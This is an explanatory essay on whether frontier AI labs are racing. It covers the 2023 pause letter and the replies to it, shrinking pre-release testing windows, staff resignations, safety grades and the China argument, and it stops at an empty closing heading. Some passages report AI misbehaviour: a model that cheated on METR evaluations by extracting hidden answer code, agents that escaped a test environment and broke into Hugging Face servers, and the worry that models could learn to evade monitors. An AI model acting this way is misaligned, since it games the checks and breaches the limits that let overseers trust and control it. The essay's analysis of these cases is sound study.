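# Are frontier AI labs locked in an out-of-control race?

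## 2022 and 2023: ChatGPT, the pause letter and the replies

Frontier AI labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI). In March 2023 the signatories of an open letter wrote that AI labs were "locked in an out-of-control race", and people have argued ever since about whether that is true. If competition prevents a company from slowing down, warnings and good intentions inside that company will change little, and the remedy has to come from agreements or laws that also cover its rivals. By December 2026 the heads of several leading labs were saying that development should slow.

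A lab builds a model in stages, starting with the largest, pretraining, in which the model learns from a vast amount of data. Engineers then train it further, partly on human ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and declines harmful requests. Before release, safety testers inside and outside the company look for dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards, and engineers fix what they can. No US law in 2023 set a minimum length for the testing window, the time these testers have with the model, so a company that feared a rival's launch could shorten it.

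### ChatGPT and Google's code red

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, earlier than it had planned to release any chatbot. Kevin Roose (2023) reported in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, a New York Times column citing current and former employees, that the company had planned to launch its new model, GPT-4, and a few chatbots in early 2023. Executives changed their minds in mid-November because some of them worried that competitors would upstage OpenAI by releasing a chatbot first, and because they wanted feedback from users. Staff were given two weeks to release a chatbot built on an older model, and they did it in thirteen days. Some employees expected little from it, since Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped a few months before. Two months after its release, ChatGPT had more than 30 million users.

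Google's management responded in December by declaring an internal "code red". Google already had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, and its own researchers had invented the method ChatGPT runs on. Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times that the company had commercial reasons for caution. Advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue, and a chatbot that answers a question outright gives people less reason to click on an advertisement. Chatbots also made things up and could produce hateful text, which was a greater risk for an established brand than for a young one. After ChatGPT's release, Google reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety (the department that deals with harmful content) and other departments to develop and release AI products in time for a conference in May.

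Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, estimated in 2025 that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He added that the product "still had a lot of issues at that time" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*).

Microsoft increased the competitive pressure on Google in February 2023. It had put about $3 billion into OpenAI since 2019 and had just agreed to invest $10 billion more. On 7 February it announced a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot that ran on a newer OpenAI model. "A race starts today", its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said, according to GeekWire. In an interview the same week, Nadella said he hoped Google would come out and compete, and added, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Bove (2023), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready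 to compete*, reports that Google had about 93% of the search market and Bing slightly over 3%. Google therefore had more to lose than Microsoft from releasing an unreliable product, which explains why Nadella welcomed the competition. Google still unveiled its own chatbot, Bard, that week. Bard made a factual error in a promotional video, and Google's parent company lost over $100 billion in market value.

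The race is on record before February 2023, Nadella's starting date, and before the release of ChatGPT, the starting point in much journalism. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI with others later that year. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried about the late stages of development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to human-level AI first. It also committed to staying at the cutting edge.

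Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, finished training its first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022 but held it back for more safety testing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid setting off a race, according to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy*. ChatGPT came out about three months later, and a race began anyway. The delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei said of the decision, "but it's not totally clear-cut."

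Figures on computing power also suggest that ChatGPT did not start the race to build bigger models, since growth barely sped up after 2022. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, found that the computation used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2022. When it added newer models, it put the recent trend at four to five times a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* currently gives a fivefold annual increase for frontier language models. However, these series do not cover quite the same models. A fourfold increase also costs far more each year than the year before, so the investment that ChatGPT attracted may have kept growth from slowing.

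On this evidence, ChatGPT sped up a race that was already under way and moved it from research into products. Within weeks, companies were releasing chatbots sooner and were willing to tolerate more public mistakes, and more investors wanted to invest.

### The letter

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published the open letter on 29 March, though the letter is dated 22 March. FLI staff wrote it in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several other nonprofits.

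The main request in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was that every AI lab immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Other AI research and the use of existing products could continue. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make a system "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and outside auditors would check them. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. They quoted OpenAI's recent statement that "at some point" it might be important for the most advanced projects to limit the growth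 of computing power behind new models, and said that point was "now".

The signatories included Bengio and Russell, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI competed with OpenAI in image generation. The list of prominent names includes three DeepMind researchers but no chief executive of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft or Meta, the companies that would have had to pause. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May and later more than 30,000. Some early signatures were fake because the text leaked before FLI had a way to verify names.

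The signatories had different fears. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, worried more about criminals using "mediocre AI" than about superhuman machines, GBH reported on the day the letter was published. Bengio did not think six months would be enough. "We have to start somewhere," he told a press conference, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer AI systems*.

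No lab announced a pause. A year later, FLI's executive director wrote in *The Pause Letter* that "if anything they have sped up" (Aguirre, 2024). In April 2023, however, Altman had said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not "for some time". By that account, OpenAI was already within the letter's proposed limit. But it did not promise to stay there, and outsiders could not check, so its rivals had no reason to hold back in return. In May, Google told its developer conference that its next large model, Gemini, was in training.

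Governments did more than companies. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) lists hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law. By March 2024 President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, 28 countries had signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, and the European Parliament had passed the AI Act. It is hard to know how much of this the letter caused, since ChatGPT itself was also alarming legislators.

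### Four claims in one phrase

"Locked in an out-of-control race" packs together several claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

1. Rivals set each lab's pace. If this is true, labs will change launch dates and spending when a competitor moves, whether or not their own product is ready.
2. Speed displaces safety work. Shorter testing windows would be evidence for this, and so would releases that went ahead before the testers had finished.
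3. No lab will stop alone. A lab that held back for long, at real cost, while its rivals carried on would be a counterexample.
4. The labs cannot slow down together. An agreement that rivals kept and outsiders could verify would refute this.

The events of 2022 and 2023 are good evidence that rivals set each lab's pace, at least for products. OpenAI brought a launch forward because it feared competitors, and Google then did the same in response to OpenAI. In December 2025 the roles were reversed. Goldman reports that Altman declared his own code red over Google's Gemini 3 and postponed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT.

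The evidence from these months about safety work is much less clear. Google moved Trust and Safety staff onto new AI products, but such staff may make a launch safer. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about seven months tuning and testing it before release, while the race was plainly under way. Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back is only a partial counterexample to the claim that no lab will stop alone, because Anthropic continued development and released Claude in March 2023, after others had launched.

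### The replies

Altman answered at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 13 April. He agreed with parts of the letter, but found it to be "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). An earlier draft of the letter had also wrongly stated that OpenAI was training GPT-5. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* reports his further objection that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4, and that these raised safety issues the letter "totally left out". This is a fair point against a pause defined by the size of training runs, which would not have restricted labs from making an existing model more capable, and more dangerous, by connecting it to other software. It is also an argument for a wider pause, which Altman did not propose.

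Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher formerly at Google, also criticized the definition, telling Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4 (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute proposed measuring power by the total computation in a training run and pausing runs above some threshold.

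Mitchell's larger complaint was about which dangers the letter chose to emphasise. She had written the 2021 paper "Stochastic Parrots", on the harms of large language models, with Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, and the letter cited it in its first footnote. The four replied that they agreed with some of the recommendations, such as labels to distinguish synthetic media from real, but that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, as Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported. They thought talk of powerful digital minds drew attention away from the people and corporations deploying these systems now. They wanted rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour, according to the summary in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter*. They also objected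 to the idea that the race had its own momentum. They argued that companies were choosing to build ever larger models because it was profitable, and that regulators could change what was profitable. This last argument is compatible with all four claims above, since profit may be why no lab stops alone, but if it is right, labs can't use the race as an excuse.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected the pause outright in a public conversation with Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher. LeCun wanted governments to regulate products and leave research alone, and compared delaying research to the Catholic Church's resistance to the printing press. The main argument was that systems like GPT-4 had a superficial grasp of the world and human-level AI was not close, so nobody could yet design safeguards for it, just as nobody can design seat belts for a car that does not exist.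 A further argument was that engineers capable of building such systems would also be capable of giving them safe objectives. The first argument depends on how far away human-level AI is, and both men expected it to take decades. The second assumes that the ability to build a powerful system brings the ability to control it, which the signatories doubted.

Ng also objected that asking labs to slow down was not "implementable" in so competitive an environment, and that forcing them to would be terrible innovation policy for a government. Although he meant this as a case against the letter, it supports much of the letter's diagnosis, because labs that can't pause due to competition are close to being "locked in".

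Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about advanced AI for two decades, thought the letter asked for too little. Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, called a six-month pause better than nothing but declined to sign. He argued that engineers in most fields learn from failures, but no one would survive a serious failure with an AI that could outwit and kill everyone. The method for controlling such a system therefore has to work on the first critical try, and he thought research into control lagged far behind research into making AI capable. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, which states would enforce, if necessary by destroying a data centre that broke the ban. MIRI has since turned from technical research to campaigning for an international halt, and PauseAI, a protest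 group that started in 2023, organises demonstrations for a treaty to pause frontier training. FLI has moved in the same direction with a 2025 statement, described by the Center for AI Safety, that seeks a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, argued the opposite in the June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. Andreessen wrote that intelligence improves human life, so delaying AI harms people by slowing medicine and economic growth. The essay also argued that AI has no desires and will not decide to kill anyone, and that executives who ask for regulation may want protection from smaller competitors. Andreessen considered China getting ahead the gravest risk, and concluded that American companies should build as fast and aggressively as they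 can. Andreessen thus accepted that there was a race and thought it a good thing. Only the argument about China bears on whether labs could slow down together, because an agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. FLI's reply was that six months is too short for anyone to catch up, which is plausible but gets weaker the longer a pause lasts.

### Why the executives did not stop

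On 30 May 2023 Altman signed a different text, a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and more than 350 others also signed (Goudarzi, 2023). So did Amodei, who in 2026 judged that a pause had made little sense in 2023. The statement contained no requests to companies. Still, the signatures make it hard to argue that the labs refused to pause because their leaders saw no danger.

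In September 2023, Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who was then FLI's president, told The Guardian that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but felt trapped in a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts safety because its rivals might, so none could pause alone. Amodei has described the same trap as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, they end up worse off than if both had kept silent. As Perrigo reports the argument, companies that take risks win customers and investors from more careful ones.

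Tegmark's account comes from private conversations. Even an executive with no wish to stop could tell a campaigner "I would stop if the others did", because saying so commits them to nothing. The statement can be tested only by offering the executive a way for everyone to stop. Nobody had one ready in 2023, since FLI had asked for a verifiable pause without working out how to verify it.

Musk's motives for signing the letter are hard to judge because he was also starting a lab to compete with OpenAI. He had incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, before the letter came out, and he announced it on 12 July, less than four months after signing. Hagy (2023) described Musk and Altman, who had both warned that AI could wipe out humanity, as racing each other to build a superintelligence that would serve human interests. A critic can conclude that Musk wanted the leading labs to stop while he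 caught up. A defender can answer that he would have preferred a general pause and, failing that, wanted his own lab in the race, much as Altman had reasoned about Google in 2015. The facts fit both accounts, and in either case xAI added a competitor to the race.

AI researchers were divided about how fast AI should progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The survey took place in late 2023, the same year as the pause letter. One question was what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. They had to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally, which removed fear of losing to a rival as a reason to prefer faster progress. About 35% chose a slower rate than the current one,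 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one. Most therefore did not want progress to slow down, and only about 5% wanted it to be much slower.

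## 2024 and 2025: did speed cut into safety testing?

Competition is more worrying if companies rush safety work along with everything else. The most direct evidence is how much time testers get, and some labs and outside testers publish the dates.

### Six months, one week, a few days

OpenAI's testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, according to the Financial Times. Its next major model, GPT-4o, came out on 13 May 2024 and was the first big test of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for checking whether a new model could contribute to a catastrophe. In July, The Washington Post reported that testers had squeezed the framework's evaluations into a single week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Three people told the Post anonymously that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry. "We basically failed at the process," one of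 them said, adding that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

OpenAI answered that it "didn't cut corners", acknowledged that the launch had been stressful, and promised more time in future. A member of the preparedness team told the Post that a week was enough to complete the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with executives that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A bad result could therefore have changed which version OpenAI released, but probably not the launch date.

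The one-week figure also covers only part of the testing. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, the model's safety document, reports that more than 100 outside red teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) had access to various versions from early March, about ten weeks before the launch. Their work continued until late June, after the model's public release.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. The report cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The model at issue was o3, which works through a problem at length before answering. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the newspaper's sources said OpenAI was trying to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Johannes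 Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said that automating tests had saved time.

At least one outside tester had more than a few days with o3. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do without human help, tested o3 and a smaller model for about three weeks by its own account, or 15 days by OpenAI's. METR still called this "a relatively short time" and expected that more effort would have drawn better performance from the models, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

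Most of the figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list the blogger miclchen compiled from system cards and testers' reports. An AI model did the research and miclchen only spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain errors. Apart from METR, the outside testers are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour; and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks.

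| Model | Released | Testers | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI's testers | about six months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | OpenAI's preparedness team | one week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI, Apollo | less than a week |
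| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

Testing windows shrank sharply between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Since then they have varied between a few days and three weeks, with no steady decline. They are short by the standard of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which since July 2025 has described at least 20 business days as appropriate for most of the serious risks it covers. Only GPT-5 came close, as METR first had access four weeks before the release.

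Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution, gave outside testers no more time than OpenAI did, and sometimes less. It described its arrangement with testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". Apollo received its first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the launch, and decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time to develop. This is the clearest case on record of a release that went ahead before an outside tester could reach a conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, noted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* that he had criticised OpenAI for narrow testing periods and that "even for Anthropic" outside testers now had only days.

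The evidence from the rest of 2026 is mixed. METR (2026) ran a minimal set of 38 hard software tasks on Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It wanted more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic. In September, Anthropic left AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time, with Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). But METR had written up its observations on Mythos 5.2 by 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the model's release on 9 November. METR had tested an early version, so Anthropic may have spent some of those weeks finishing the model.

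Much less is known about the other labs. Google said that outside groups had "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists model evaluations done in partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic, but none with Google, Meta or xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic are easier to criticise because they disclose more, and a lab that publishes no dates may well test for less time than either of them.

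### What a short window can and cannot catch

A shorter testing window is not always worse, because computers can run many tests in parallel that once took experts weeks. Three weeks in 2025 may allow about as much testing as six months did in 2022. But when a model does the evaluating, it may overlook in another version of itself whatever it overlooks in its own work. Mowshowitz observed that most of the Opus 4.6 system card consisted of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision.

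Some releases also need less testing because they change little. METR usually measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, against 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, and judged it a low-risk incremental improvement. Because small improvements add up, METR also projected the trend six months ahead and got a worst case of about 13 hours, which it still considered too low for an AI takeover to be likely. For parts of this argument, it relied on statements from OpenAI that it did not verify, for example that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide its reasoning. The reliability of a two-week test of this kind therefore depends on whether those statements are true.

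Testers can save more time by starting on a checkpoint, a version of the model that is still being trained. Little is lost if the checkpoint is close to the final model and passes by a wide margin. OpenAI says its checkpoints are nearly identical to the models it releases, but a former technical employee told the Financial Times that testing them instead of the final model was bad practice. The newspaper also found a larger gap in OpenAI's testing. The company had said it would fine-tune models (train them further on specialised data) to see how much they could help a determined user with something like a biological weapon, but it had done this only with older, less capable models.

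A short testing period is most likely to miss dangers nobody has thought to look for. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*, one person told the Financial Times that testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. Testers can add what they learn to the next model's test suite, which makes known dangers quicker to check, but the next unknown danger may again take months to find.

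More time does not solve every testing problem either, and better access may help evaluators more than extra weeks. In June 2026 METR had the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and still could not measure it properly because the model cheated on the tests, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, since OpenAI had evidently been able to notice and report it. But METR warned that later models might simply get better at evading the monitors, and that no traditional pre-release evaluation could rule this out because doing so requires deep access to a lab's internal systems.

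### Who launched when

OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. The timing alone proves little in an industry with so many events, but The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that OpenAI's executives had wanted to present the model before the conference and draw attention away from Google. If that is right, competition set the launch date, which in turn reduced the time for testing. This is the best-documented example of this effect, although the evidence for both steps comes from anonymous sources.

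OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, less than two weeks after declaring a code red over Gemini 3. Fidji Simo, then its chief executive of applications, told reporters that the code red had helped but was not the reason the model came out that week. That is plausible, because a company cannot build such a model in ten days, but it can bring forward the launch of one that is nearly finished. Altman is not known to have postponed any safety work, so the code red is no evidence that competition reduced the time OpenAI's testers had.

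Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 twelve weeks later on 1 September, and Fable 5.2 ten weeks after that on 9 November. (Fable is the version for general use, and Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users.) This quick, fairly regular pace could come from competition or from a steady supply of improvements. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) does acknowledge a trade-off. To release the model "both safely and quickly", the company set the safeguards cautiously, so that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. By this account, Anthropic gained speed by inconveniencing some customers, which is a smaller sacrifice than skipping tests. This suggests that a lab under pressure has some choice about what to give up.

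### What staff said

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future, much more capable AI, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it. William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. Fortune (2024) reported that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left in the few months up to August.

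This testimony should be discounted somewhat, because people who resign are more likely than their colleagues to be unhappy, and Leike went to Anthropic, a direct competitor. But confidentiality agreements also discouraged people from speaking at all. In June 2024 a group of current and former employees, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", asking AI companies to release staff from such agreements so that they could warn regulators and the public. The letter contains little about testing. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

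A former employee quoted in Briefly's *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* linked the hurry more directly to rivals, saying that with Google and Anthropic ahead, OpenAI had "less of a luxury to slow down". The article describes researchers leaving over research direction and resources, so long-term research in general lost out there, not only safety work.

More people left in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called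 the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote. OpenAI said it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The dispute grew out of an incident in July, when a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored, and believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for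 putting safety above its near-term interests. OpenAI said that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

Even if the researchers' account is accurate, the dismissals are weak evidence of a race, because the dispute was over what staff may share with outsiders, and a company with no competitors might also want to keep an embarrassing incident private. The researchers also feared that colleagues would now hesitate to disagree openly. If they are right, the public may learn less about testing windows, since much of what it knows about them came from people inside OpenAI who were willing to talk.

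### Two outside assessments

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which also wrote the pause letter, published its latest grades for nine AI companies. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas against an absolute standard, and the institute averaged the results. These are the overall grades and three of the six areas, from the Future of Life Institute's scorecard:

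| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had fallen since the December 2025 edition, and Meta had risen. The institute campaigns for limits on AI and chose the indicators, and one of its seven reviewers, Stuart Russell, had been consulted on the pause letter. A panel with those views may well grade every company harshly, but there is less reason to expect it to favour Anthropic over xAI, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the grades themselves.

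The grades cannot show that competition caused the failings. If anything, the range from C+ to F is evidence against a simple version of the race argument, since all nine companies compete and some still do much more about safety than others. The finding most relevant to racing is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, and some had made pausing depend on what competitors do.

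METR looked at one company, Anthropic, in more depth. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed with "low" as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could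 have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not check much of it independently.

METR had far more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI systems take over AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Neither review examined whether competition had rushed Anthropic. But if models are safe mainly because they are not yet capable enough to do great harm, every gain in capability reduces the margin of safety, even if the lab never shortens its tests.

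## 2025 to early 2026: why no lab would stop alone

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. A week later, DeepSeek's chatbot was the top free app in Apple's store and stock markets were falling around the world. The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI* reported that investors had assumed better AI required ever more computing power, an assumption R1 appeared to undermine. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the model impressive, welcomed the competition and added, "we will pull up some releases", according to The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*.

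This is an open admission that a rival had changed OpenAI's schedule, but the change may have been small. OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, and Altman had already said on 17 January, before R1 appeared, that it would ship in about two weeks. R1 did not lead American companies to spend less, either. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced for 2026 at $650 billion.

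US policy changed at the same time. On the day R1 came out, President Trump revoked Biden's order requiring developers to share safety test results with the government. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". In July, the White House published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the administration's aim to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers".

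Rivalry with China already shaped American policy under Biden. The Wire China reported that he limited chip exports partly to secure a lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Trump has relaxed some of those limits, allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. He also dropped the other half of Biden's policy, the attempt to coordinate on safety.

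### The China argument

Opponents of slowing down argue that Chinese labs would carry on, take the lead and hand an authoritarian government the most powerful technology in the world. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a version of this argument that appeals to people worried about safety. He argued that a country needs a comfortable lead over its rival so that it can give up part of that lead to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes the United States would use its lead that way, and that China would neither attack first nor reject American terms. They also point out that an AI system beyond human control would endanger the country that built it as much as its rival.

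People who study China disagree about whether it is racing for the same goal. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. In Brookings' account, Chinese companies compete mainly on efficiency, on getting people to adopt their free models, and on putting AI into cars, phones and robots. They do this partly because export controls leave them short of chips. Brookings names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions who do talk about AGI.

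Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* draws the opposite conclusion from Chinese policy documents. Beijing's city government and national ministries backed an institute for AGI in 2020, and Shanghai started a programme covering several kinds of AGI research in April 2025. That month Xi Jinping urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because Xi was talking about AI in general and the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would cover any large chatbot. Wu's statement that AGI is a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal is much clearer evidence. Some Chinese labs and officials seem to want AGI, but these documents do not show a national crash programme to build it first.

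The China argument does not strictly need such a programme, because a Chinese lab that only wanted to sell good products could still overtake American labs that had stopped. How quickly it could do so is uncertain. Some Chinese labs have trained their models partly on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, so a pause by American labs would also slow these labs to some extent. Brookings thinks distillation explains only part of their progress. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* says the United States is ahead in using AI to automate AI research, and predicts that the gap will grow soon. This supports FLI's reply that nobody could catch up during a six-month pause.

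The China argument also explains little of how American labs compete with each other. Altman was responding to Google, not China, when he declared a code red over Gemini, and so was OpenAI when it scheduled GPT-4o to upstage Google, if The Wall Street Journal's report is right.

### An illustration: two labs and one prize

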